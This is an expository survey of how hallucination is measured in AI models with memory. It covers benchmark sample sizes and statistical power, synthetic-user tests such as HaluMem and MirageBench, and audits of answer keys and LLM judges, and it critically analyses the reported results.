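Published memory tests often have hundreds or thousands of questions about very few people. HaluMem, by Chen and colleagues, has about 3,500 questions on 20 users. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PerMem-Bench, which also has 20 users, a number chosen to limit the cost of generating the conversations and running memory systems on them. DolphinBench, which Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) built at the memory company Mem0, has 600 tasks for three people: a startup chief executive, an infrastructure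 engineer and a product manager.

Sources give different sizes for LoCoMo, the set of long conversations that Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. *MemMark* (2026) reports ten conversations and 1,986 questions in the public version, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) gives the same number of questions. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) reports 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, while Pakhomov and colleagues report 7,512 questions but only ten conversations. The larger counts probably belong to an earlier version, since the two papers that give them also describe shorter conversations than Maharana and colleagues do. The table uses the public version and treats each two-speaker conversation as one group.

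The last two columns apply the design effect, first with a modest correlation and then with the 0.2 used above.

| Test | Invented people | Questions or tasks | Worth if *r* = 0.05 | Worth if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maren's test | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| DolphinBench | 3 | 600 | 55 | 15 |
| LoCoMo | 10 pairs | 1,986 | 183 | 49 |
| PersonaBench | 15 | 582 | 201 | 68 |
| PerMem-Bench, static version | 20 | About 1,060 | 294 | 93 |
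| PerMem-Bench, dynamic version | 20 | About 1,940 | 334 | 96 |
| HaluMem | 20 | About 3,500 | 361 | 98 |

The two versions of PerMem-Bench have the same 20 users. The dynamic version follows them for longer, through changes such as a new job or hobby, and has nearly twice as many questions. If *r* is 0.2, the extra 880 or so questions improve the estimate for users in general only as much as three independent questions would. They may still be worth having, because they test whether a memory system handles such changes.

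LongMemEval is less exposed to this problem because, as *LycheeMemory V2* notes, it pairs each question with its own long chat history. Many studies use fewer LoCoMo questions than the table shows because they leave out the adversarial ones. *LycheeMemory V2*, for example, keeps 1,540 of the 1,986.

### Comparing two assistants

Developers often want to know which of two systems hallucinates less, and this takes more questions than estimating a single rate, because both results are uncertain. Suppose one system hallucinates on 5% of questions and the other on 10%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If each system answers its own set of questions, the number needed per system is approximately

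(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For hallucination rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 questions per system.

| True hallucination rates | Questions per system |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 40% | 29 |

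A test with a few dozen questions would usually miss a drop in the hallucination rate from 10% to 5%, even though that would be a considerable improvement. These figures assume that the questions are independent. With 20 questions per user and a correlation of *r* = 0.2 between questions about the same user, the required number of questions rises from 430 to about 2,100, drawn from just over 100 users.

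Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small model that sorted customer-support tickets, treating the results on the full set of 120 tickets as the truth. Arawjo then drew 20 of the tickets at random thousands of times to see what a small test would have shown. Choosing the prompt with the highest score meant picking an inferior one in 43% of the draws. Using proper intervals prevented that mistake, but only by leaving the choice unresolved. With 20 tickets, the intervals ruled out even the worst prompt just 3% of the time, compared with 97% for 80 tickets. The 97% figure may be a little too high, since samples of 80 from the same 120 tickets share most of their tickets.

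If both systems answer the same questions, the developer has to write only 430 questions instead of 860. Even fewer are often enough, because some questions are hard for every system, and when both systems fail on the same question, the failures cancel out. Only the questions on which exactly one system hallucinates help show which is better. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, both systems hallucinate on four, the better one alone on one, and the worse one alone on six. Their rates are still 5% and 10%, but about 210 shared questions are now enough. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, the developer would still need about 430.

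For a very small test, the developer can do the calculation by hand. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Five disagreements would all favor the same system 6% of the time (2 × 1/32), and six would do so 3% of the time. On Maren's ten questions, the difference between two assistants would meet the usual 5% standard if one beat the other on at least six questions and lost on none, or beat it on at least eight and lost on one.

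Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons as well. Arawjo disagrees on this point, having found that an older method, the Bonett–Price interval, runs much faster and performs better in the worst cases. Both consider the usual formula unsuitable for small tests.

The same arithmetic applies to DolphinBench, although it counts completed tasks rather than hallucinations. Rathi and colleagues report that, with one agent and the model GPT-5.6-Luna, their company's memory system, Mem0, completed 70.67% of the tasks, ahead of Hindsight with 69.50% and Honcho with 68.50%. Mem0 led Hindsight by seven tasks out of 600. That lead would meet the 5% standard only if their results differed on no more than nine tasks, eight in favor of Mem0 and one against, which is unlikely for two products that work differently. Honcho finished ahead of Mem0 with Claude Sonnet 5 in a different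 agent. The tasks also concern only three people, which adds uncertainty that this calculation leaves out. Rathi and colleagues have published the verdict on every task, so anyone can count how often the systems' results differed.

### Running the same questions again

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a developer with ten questions might ask each one 100 times and report a hallucination rate based on 1,000 answers. Repeating the questions gives a very precise rate for those ten but adds little information about any others.

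Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, ran two sets of questions about compass directions, one of 100 and one of 5,760, up to 30 times on each of six models. They wanted to know how many runs were needed for an average score that would barely change if someone repeated the experiment. With the models' randomness at the lowest setting available, three runs were usually enough to predict the score to within a range of one percentage point.

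The narrow range is easy to misread because repeating the same questions does little to show how a model would score on new ones. In one comparison, Blackwell and colleagues ran the 100 questions 90 times on the same model through two suppliers. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a statistically significant difference. But with a score of 84% on 100 questions, the margin of error for a new set of similar questions is about seven points either way, and the repeats could not reduce that margin by much.

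The design effect explains why. Repeated answers to one question form a group, like questions about one user, and their correlation is usually high because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If *r* is 0.8, asking ten questions 100 times each has a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 12 independent ones. Rewording the questions has a similar limit. In the MMLU data, Neuhof and Benjamini found that the differences between models varied much more from subject to subject than from one wording to another.

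Repeats are still useful when a particular question matters in its own right. An assistant that invents a medicine for Maren once in ten attempts will pass a single run 90% of the time, but asking 30 times would catch the error at least once 96% of the time. The developer would still need questions about other people to learn whether the assistant invents medicines for them too.

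## Controlled experiments with synthetic users

Synthetic users let a tester change one part of a test, such as whether the assistant has a memory, and keep the rest the same. Researchers have used this to find where memory systems fail and what leads models to make things up about their users.

### Following facts through a memory system

If an assistant gives Maren Tolliver an old job title, the answer alone doesn't show which part of the memory system failed. HaluMem, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, checks each operation separately. They made its users in six stages:

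1. A program drafts a profile from a short description of a person, and GPT-4o checks and refines it. The profile has stable facts, current circumstances such as job and health, and six to eight preferences.
2. The generator plans how the person's life will change. Career events usually bring the changes in work, health and social status, while preferences change at random.
3. It turns this plan into a dated series of events, beginning with the user's introduction to the assistant.
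4. For each event, it outlines a conversation and lists the facts that a memory system should store from it.
5. It writes the conversations, plants false statements in them, and checks the listed facts against the finished text.
6. It writes questions and links each answer to the facts that support it.

The resulting test has 20 users, each with about 69 conversations. It contains 14,948 facts to store, 3,122 of which update earlier facts, and 3,467 questions. Eight people checked about half of the conversations and judged 95.7% of the facts and answers correct. A longer version of the test adds unrelated exchanges about mathematics and general knowledge, which lengthen each user's history from about 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a million.

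The assistant makes all 2,648 of the planted false statements. Each resembles a real fact about the user, who neither confirms nor corrects it. For example, the assistant might say that Maren's terrier must love the garden, and Maren, who has a greyhound, might carry on talking about her asthma. The memory system should not store the claim that Maren has a terrier.

Questions that could lead a model to make up an answer are also far more common in HaluMem than in LongMemEval, where 6% of questions test abstention. In HaluMem, 828 questions are about something the user never mentioned and 769 contain a premise that contradicts the history. Together they make up 46% of the test.

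Chen and colleagues check the memory after each conversation that contains facts to store, and calculate a separate set of rates for each operation. The main ones are:

recall = facts stored correctly / facts that should have been stored

false-memory resistance = planted falsehoods ignored / all planted falsehoods

update hallucination rate = updates made wrongly / all updates required

answer hallucination rate = wrong or invented answers / all questions

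They also score the accuracy of everything the system stored. GPT-4o writes and grades the answers for every memory system, so differences between systems should come mainly from their memories. The table gives the results for the shorter histories.

| System | Recall | Accuracy of stored memories | Falsehoods ignored | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
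| Zep | – | – | – | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |

(Zep has no function that lists everything it stored from a conversation, so its first three scores are missing.)

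Many of the errors arise when the systems store memories, before anyone asks a question. Of the five systems with a recall score, only MemOS stored more than half of the facts it should have. The systems did better on the facts that Chen and colleagues had rated as important. When recall is weighted by importance, Mem0's score rises from 43% to 65%. But no system's stored memories scored above 62% for accuracy, so much of what they kept was wrong or only partly right.

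Memobase ignored the largest share of planted falsehoods, but it also missed about 85% of the true facts, and a system that stored nothing would ignore every falsehood. MemOS stored more true facts than any other system, but it also stored more than half of the false ones. With the longer histories, it ignored only 28.9% of the falsehoods.

The longer histories also show that the answer hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. Mem0's recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%, and its share of right answers fell from 53.0% to 28.1%. But its hallucination rate improved slightly, from 19.2% to 17.3%, because it left twice as many questions unanswered.

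Six of the nine authors work at MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, which came first on most measures. They have published the data and code, so competitors can repeat the test, and they report the poor result on planted falsehoods along with the good ones. Still, a test's designers decide which facts are worth storing, and a long list favors a system that stores a lot. MemOS stored 71,793 memories from the shorter histories, compared with 16,291 for Mem0. The four systems in the middle are within 2.5 points of each other on right answers, too close to rank with confidence with only 20 users in the test.

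### Why so few updates were wrong

All six systems have an update hallucination rate below 2%, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as the best result in the study, because very few facts reach the update stage. A system can't replace a job title it never stored. The rate is the number of wrong updates divided by all the updates the system should have made, including those it missed. The last column below divides wrong updates only by the updates the system made.

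| System | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Wrong, as a share of updates made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62.1% | 0.42% | 37.5% | 0.7% |
| Zep | 47.3% | 0.42% | 52.3% | 0.9% |
| Mem0 | 25.5% | 0.45% | 74.0% | 1.7% |
| Mem0-Graph | 24.5% | 0.26% | 75.2% | 1.1% |
| Supermemory | 16.4% | 1.15% | 82.5% | 6.6% |
| Memobase | 5.2% | 0.55% | 94.3% | 9.6% |

Memobase missed about 2,940 of the 3,122 updates it should have made. Of the roughly 180 it did make, 17 were wrong, so its error rate is nearly one in ten when only those updates are counted, rather than about one in 180 when all 3,122 are. The other systems have lower error rates by the same measure, and four are still below 2%, but three of those four missed more than half of the updates they should have made.

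A missed update can still cause a hallucination later. If the memory contains the old job title but not the new one, the assistant will probably give the old one when the user asks. HaluMem then records a wrong answer, although it classified the update for the same fact only as missed.

### What models add to three facts

HaluMem uses questions with definite answers, but people also ask assistants to write things such as letters, in which an assistant can invent a great deal without being asked a factual question. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (August 2026) measured this kind of over-inference in *The Personalization Mirage* with a test called MirageBench.

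MirageBench has 150 synthetic users. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three statements from the user. Alex Chen, for instance, says he works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, he went rock climbing last weekend, and his cat Pixel knocked over his coffee. The model then performs six tasks for him, such as choosing a birthday present or describing his home.

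Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, splits each response into separate claims about the user and sorts them into four classes. The shares in the table are averages over the 12 models tested.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | A user who loved going climbing enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
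| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | A software engineer's home is modern and functional | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no support | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure | 31.1% |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes. A guess that happens to match the hidden profile still counts as over-inference. Across 143,616 claims, the rate averaged 41.6% and ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small model.

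The rate depended more on the task than on the model.

| Task | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday present | 27.0% |

A model can infer a present from a stated hobby, but Alex said nothing that describes his home. The instructions also encourage guessing by requiring every model to be specific and personalized. Because the question about the home is worded as what the model *thinks* it looks like, most users would take the answer as a guess. The recommendation letter is more worrying because its reader will take it as fact. Models asked to make the letter "convincing" credited users with leadership and mentoring that nobody had mentioned.

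Some claims counted as over-inference are harmless. The judge may not treat the user's request as evidence, so "you are planning a weekend trip" counts as unsupported even when the user has just asked for help with one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the over-inference rate an upper bound for such tasks.

They also gave the models the same three facts and asked for a list of reasonable inferences, with reasoning. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. This standard may be more lenient than the one for over-inference, but the gap between the two rates is so large that the models can probably identify many weak guesses and still make them when a task calls for detail.

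To check the judge, one person labeled 400 claims without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred. Because this check used only one annotator, it doesn't measure how often people would disagree with each other. One of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, comes from the judge's developer and had the second-lowest rate, which is a reason to repeat the marking with a different judge.

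### People who fit a stereotype and people who don't

Sun and colleagues divided the users into three groups of 50. Stereotypical users, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga, match common expectations. Counter-stereotypical users, like Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds, go against them. Neutral users neither match common expectations nor go against them.

| Group | Stereotype | Fabricated | Total over-inference |
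|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

(The figures don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

All 12 models over-inferred less about the counter-stereotypical users than about the stereotypical ones, by 4.0 to 10.5 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that stereotypes account for part of the over-inference. The breakdown supports this conclusion, since about five points of the 7.8-point gap between the two groups come from claims that the judge classed as stereotypes.

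The experiment does not isolate the effect of the stereotype, however, because the groups contain different people who reveal different facts. Derek's three statements mention his pupils, his girlfriend, his knitting and his deadlift record, which gives a model more information than a statement about a cat spilling coffee. If counter-stereotypical users tend to reveal more unusual details, models may invent less about them for that reason. The agreement among the models does not rule this out, because all 12 were tested on the same 150 people. A stricter test would keep the three statements the same and change only the user's gender or occupation.

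### Asking a model to check itself

After each task, the model also sorted its own claims into the four classes. If these self-assessments were accurate, a developer would not need a separate judge.

Qwen3-8B classed only 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest figure of any model, while the judge gave it the highest rate, 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 had the highest self-reported rate, 58.2%, but the judge put it at 43.1%. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, which would mean that models reporting less over-inference tend to over-infer more.

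The evidence for this reversal is weak. It rests on 12 models, several of them from the same developers, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero, running from −0.90 to +0.06. Sun and colleagues call the finding exploratory. The two rankings also come from different lists of claims. In GPT-5.5's responses, the model itself found about 34 claims on average, and the judge found 12. The figures do support a narrower warning that a developer should not choose between models by comparing how much over-inference each one reports in its own responses.

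Self-assessment was more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's marks for its own responses could identify the half with the most over-inference. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and most scored at least 0.75. A developer could use these marks to decide which responses to check first.

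Unsupported guesses do more harm if a memory system keeps them. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The pilot had only two users, and its instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless the user contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable. But the models never removed a guess in response to a later message that contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

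### When a user's history spoils a factual answer

A stored history can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built PFQABench to measure this in *When Personalization Misleads*. It combines 500 chat histories and 500 personal questions from LongMemEval with 500 factual questions from two general-knowledge sets. They kept half of each kind for the final test.

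The researchers chose factual questions that resembled each user's past chats but could not be answered from them. For every conversation in a user's history, a search program found the ten most similar factual questions. The program then ranked these by how often they came up and how closely they matched, and the researchers drew one question per user from the top 100.

Factual accuracy ranged from 8.8% to 40.4% across three fairly small models and four ways of supplying the history. The researchers then added a detector that checks inside the model for signs that the history is distorting an answer. When it finds them, the program removes the history's effect on the model's internal state. Accuracy on the same questions rose to between 58.0% and 85.6%, so the models could answer most of them.

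That is strong evidence that something in the personalized prompt did harm, but the history may not be the only cause. The prompts tell the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which is a bad instruction for questions the history can't answer. A model that follows it may reply that the chats don't mention the subject, and the judge marks that reply wrong because it lacks the correct answer. An accuracy of 8.8% therefore doesn't mean the other 91.2% of answers were hallucinations. The instruction can't explain all of the harm, though, because in one of the four setups, accuracy fell as the researchers put more of the history into the prompt.

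A second experiment in the same paper was poorly controlled. Small models played students and larger ones taught them, with or without a user's history. Students of the personalized teachers scored 10.5 points lower on average. But the ordinary teachers were instructed to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation for a beginner, while the personalized teachers were instructed to give a concise answer from the chat history. The lower scores may therefore be due to less thorough explanations rather than to personalization.

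### Questions about things that never happened

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 questions about false memories, such as "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?" The user never said this, so the assistant should not agree. The benchmark has 1,700 questions in all, based on 20 speakers from LoCoMo. Most of the others test whether an assistant repeats itself or brings up personal details when they aren't relevant.

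Hu and colleagues ran the same models without a memory system and with each of four. GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 (goes along with the false memory completely) to 100 (resists it completely).

| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |

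Every memory system made every model in the table worse, but the way Hu and colleagues chose the questions made a drop likely. They started with 10,000 candidate questions, and reviewers compared an answer given with memory to one given without. A question stayed in the test only if the answer with memory was less appropriate. The questions are useful for comparing memory systems on difficult cases or checking whether a fix works, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often memory causes this problem.

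Three of the four models scored below 37 without memory, even though the selection favored questions that a model without memory had handled better. These low scores are therefore harder to attribute to the selection. Some of the tendency to agree with a false memory must come from the language model itself, and improving the memory system would not remove that part.

Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing what the memory system passes to the model. The most effective filters raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but often lowered scores for remembering real facts on LoCoMo, by up to 8.5%. Developers who add such a filter therefore need to test it on both benchmarks.

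### 440 right out of 442

Gadzhiev and Kislov report that their company's system, Synthius-Mem, correctly answered 440 of 442 adversarial LoCoMo questions (99.55%). These questions assume something that the speakers never said, and they concern 20 speakers in ten conversations.

Gadzhiev and Kislov attribute the result to how the system stores information. It extracts facts into a separate profile for each speaker and treats an empty search result as a reason not to answer. Many other systems search the conversation for the most similar passages, which always returns something, whether or not it answers the question.

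They also tested four simpler methods on the same questions.

| Method | Adversarial questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthius-Mem | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Running summary and recent messages | 97.7% | 27.9% |
| Last 20 turns only | 96.5% | 31.3% |
| Three most similar sessions | 95.9% | 57.7% |
| Whole conversation | 87.8% | 85.5% |

A method that forgets nearly everything scores above 96% on the adversarial questions because it often declines to answer. Synthius-Mem beat the running summary by only about eight questions out of 442. Its adversarial score is impressive only alongside its overall score of 94.4%.

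The comparison with the simpler methods is flawed because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers for Synthius-Mem and Gemini 3 Flash wrote them for the others, so some of the difference may come from the models. GPT-4.1-mini also marked all the answers, including its own, and Gadzhiev and Kislov count a hedged reply to an adversarial question as correct. Their paper also has inconsistent figures, giving the adversarial score as 99.9% in one place and the score for questions about time as both 94.2% and 89.3%.

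If the 442 questions were independent, the exact 95% interval for the error rate would be about 0.05% to 1.6%. But they come from only ten conversations, and with the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, they would carry about as much information as 46 independent questions. Even a perfect score on 46 questions is compatible with an error rate of 6%. The result supports the claim that Synthius-Mem rarely accepts this kind of false premise in these ten conversations, at least when GPT-4.1-mini marks the answers using an answer key that has its own faults. The 0.4% error rate is not an estimate of how often the system makes things up about its users overall, because false premises are only one of many situations in which it could do so.

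### From controlled tests to ordinary use

These experiments are most useful when they show a developer what to repair. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) took this furthest in *MemFail*, designing each task to strain a particular part of a memory system. In one task, a text describes a character who does something only under a certain condition. For example, Captain Aurelio recites a proverb only when someone offers him black tea. One memory system kept the proverb but lost the condition, so the assistant answered "maybe" when asked whether he would recite it after someone offered him biscuits.

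For every fact an answer needs, a judge checks whether the system stored any trace of it, kept the important details, retrieved it, and used it correctly. The first check that fails identifies the faulty stage. On 100 examples that people also labeled, the judge chose the same stage as they did 98.4% of the time.

Garg and colleagues could then change one part at a time. When they stored whole conversations instead of summaries, the system no longer lost details such as the black tea, but it had more trouble finding facts scattered over several conversations. A stronger language model improved the memory systems little and sometimes made them worse. Without such a test, a developer could spend a lot of money on a better model before learning this from users' complaints.

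Garg and colleagues say that their scores are a diagnostic signal and do not predict performance in deployment. One reason is that the tester chooses the mix of questions. In MirageBench, if 90% of the claims came from choosing presents and 10% from describing homes, the average over-inference rate for those two tasks would be 30%. With the proportions reversed, the same models would average 55%. Many everyday requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet, call for no claims about the user, so a test made up of those would give a much lower rate per response.

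The tester also decides how much each user reveals and how users react to mistakes. MirageBench users reveal exactly three facts, and HaluMem users never challenge a planted falsehood. Those choices make the results easier to interpret, but synthetic users can't show how often such situations arise in ordinary use, which a developer needs to know to estimate the hallucination rate there.

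## Audits of answer keys and automatic judges

A hallucination rate depends on an answer key and, in most published tests, on a language model that judges responses against it. Both the key and the judge make errors. If the key lists the wrong breed for Maren Tolliver's dog, an assistant that reads her record correctly is marked as hallucinating, which raises the rate. The rate falls when the judge accepts a wrong breed, because a real hallucination goes uncounted. The tester can't tell from the total how many errors of each kind occurred.

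### Wrong answers in the LoCoMo key

In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs checked the reference answers to 1,540 LoCoMo questions and found 99 faulty ones, or 6.4%. Some contain facts that no speaker mentioned. One answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker wrote only "this beauty", and the caption of the accompanying picture is "a red sports car". The car's model appears only in the search term for a stock photo, and memory systems never see that term. Other answers give the wrong date, such as the Sunday when someone says "last Saturday" on a Thursday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a remark to the wrong speaker.

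A system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% against this key, which is a serious problem when measuring a low error rate. If a memory system got 2% of the questions wrong, the faulty entries could add three times as many apparent errors as there were real ones.

Penfield Labs sells a memory product, which it does not mention in its post, so it competes with some of the companies whose scores it questions. But it has published a list of all 99 errors for others to check, and a separate team found a similar share. In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found faulty reference answers for 19 of the 314 questions (6.1%) they used from two LoCoMo conversations. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, noticed many of the errors independently. They also work for a memory company, and they took the 6.4% figure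 from an online discussion rather than estimating it themselves.

Petrov and colleagues also object that some of LoCoMo's reference answers are guesses. One question is "What might John's financial status be?" and the expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The only evidence listed is John's remark that his kids "have so much and others don't". Petrov and colleagues complain that this tests reasoning instead of memory. The problem is worse in a hallucination test, because an assistant earns the point by over-inferring and loses it by abstaining.

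### What the judge accepted

Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It generated a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions and had the judge grade them with the settings and instructions used in published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of the wrong answers.

Most of the answers that passed were vague, naming the right topic but leaving out every specific detail. For example, an assistant might answer Maren's question about her dog's breed with "You've told me about your dog and your walks together." Such answers passed nearly two-thirds of the time, so the 63% figure seems to describe mainly vague answers. But the judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

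The 89% detection rate for specific errors matters more for counting hallucinations, because a vague reply may not assert anything false. This judge would miss about one specific error in nine, and it would greatly overstate how much a system remembers when that system gives vague answers.

The judge's leniency distorts a comparison only to the extent that the systems give vague answers, and the audit did not measure how often they do. It therefore does not support Penfield Labs' conclusion that score differences smaller than 63% cannot be interpreted.

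### Judges checked on real answers

Two other audits used answers that memory systems had actually produced, and both found much better agreement between judges and people.

Yu and colleagues had three annotators review 5,068 verdicts by an automatic judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, covering 13 methods on 100 LongMemEval questions and 12 methods on their 314 LoCoMo questions. The annotators' majority decision matched the judge's verdict 93.5% of the time. They could see the verdict they were checking, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

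The 93.5% combines two quite different patterns, which become visible when right and wrong answers are counted separately. (The totals for LoCoMo are approximate because they come from rounded scores.)

| Test | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 18 of 983 (1.8%) | 16 of 317 (5.0%) |
| LoCoMo | 293 of about 2,480 (12%) | 1 of about 1,280 (0.1%) |

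On LoCoMo, the judge missed almost no errors but rejected about 12% of the right answers. It treated "3" and "3 weddings" as different answers, and it sometimes failed to match "last week" to the date in the key. If a response gave the right answer and then added a caution such as "no exact date is given", the judge might ignore the answer. This last fault penalizes caution that developers trying to reduce hallucination would want to encourage.

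The false alarms affected some systems more than others. Correcting the verdicts raised one method's LoCoMo score by 11 points and another's by only 4. A simple search method went from two points behind the memory system NanoMemory to two points ahead.

The other audit is much smaller. For *EvalMem* (2026), annotators marked 120 answers drawn at random from runs on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a third test, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge, GPT-5-mini, on 116 of them, or 96.7%. With so few answers, the exact 95% interval for the rate of disagreement runs from 0.9% to 8.3%, so the result doesn't show that this judge was more accurate than the one that Yu and colleagues used. (The MirageBench judge's 95% agreement with a single annotator is in the same range.)

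The few disagreements in *EvalMem* involved answers that a hallucination test particularly needs to score correctly, including hedged guesses at unanswerable questions and long answers that mixed the right value with outdated details. Judging by the mix in the three tests, the sample probably contained only about 23 unanswerable questions, so the 96.7% agreement is weak evidence that the judge can recognize an invented answer.

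### Why the audits disagree

The 63% and the 93.5% measure different things, so the same judge could do badly on one test and well on the other. Every answer in the Penfield Labs test was wrong, and most of those that passed were vague, which made them hard to mark. Answers from real systems are usually easier to mark because they give the right name, a plainly different name, or no name at all. If 1% of a system's answers were wrong in this vague way, a judge that accepted 63% of them would lose only about 0.6 percentage points of agreement.

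A judge's agreement with people also depends on how common hallucinations are. If 2% of answers are hallucinations, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 98% of the time but catch no hallucinations. A developer needs to know both the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of hallucinations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good answers it approves.

The type of answer may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o-mini is older and smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the two audits may have used different marking instructions. To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to give both sets of answers to the same judge.

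Testing a judge on natural answers shows how far to trust a reported hallucination rate, while testing it on deliberately misleading ones exposes weaknesses that may matter later. If a developer keeps adjusting an assistant to raise its score, the assistant may drift toward wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### The same answers, judged again

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, September 2026, revised October 1) examines how much a score changes when parts of the evaluation change. It studies Archivist, a memory product made by Chanhnourack's own company, mainly using the 500 questions of LongMemEval. In Archivist, ordinary software selects the relevant passages from the user's history, and a language model then writes the answer. Chanhnourack could therefore keep the passages fixed while changing the judge or the answering model.

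Archivist got 479 questions right in one run and 475 in another, with Claude Opus 5 writing the answers and GPT-4o judging them. When GPT-4o judged the first run's answers again, three verdicts changed and the score fell to 478. A competing system has a published score of 478, so Archivist's one-question lead in its better run is no evidence that Archivist is better.

Switching judges changed the total by only a few questions, but most of the change came from the 30 unanswerable ones. The table shows how three judges marked the same answers from the first run.

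| Judge | All 500 questions | 470 answerable | 30 unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 479 | 452 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 472 | 450 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 469 | 449 | 20 |

Depending on the judge, the assistant failed to abstain on 10%, 27% or 33% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o and GLM-5.3 agreed on 98.6% of all answers, and a developer who looked only at that figure would not see how much the failure rate depends on the judge.

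Some of this disagreement is about what counts as abstaining. In three of the disputed replies, the assistant corrected the question's false premise and then answered a related question. GPT-4o counted this as abstaining and GLM-5.3 did not. The tester would reduce these disagreements by stating in the judge's instructions how to grade such replies.

Changing the answering model had a far larger effect on the total. With the same passages, scores ranged from 93 for a small Nemotron model to 479 for Claude Opus 5, so a memory system's published score may depend as much on the model that writes the answers as on the memory system itself. The four strongest models scored between 465 and 479. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 436 but correctly declined 29 of the 30 unanswerable questions, the most of any model, although 29 and 27 are too close to rank. Chanhnourack warns that the models also differed in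 the tools and background text available to them, which may explain part of the spread.

The audit also used negative controls, which are cases chosen to reveal a false success. Before accepting a set of verdicts, Chanhnourack normally tested the judge on about a dozen answers known to be right and about a dozen known to be wrong. The judge passed these checks, but catching 12 out of 12 wrong answers is compatible with missing up to 22% of them in general.

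Another control prevented a harmful change to the product. Chanhnourack had added a step in which a model checked each draft answer and could revise it. This step corrected 3 of 12 wrong answers, so a developer who had tried it only on known failures would probably have kept it. But it also spoiled 11 of 58 right answers. At that rate, it would have spoiled about 90 of the roughly 475 right answers in the full test while correcting a handful of wrong ones.

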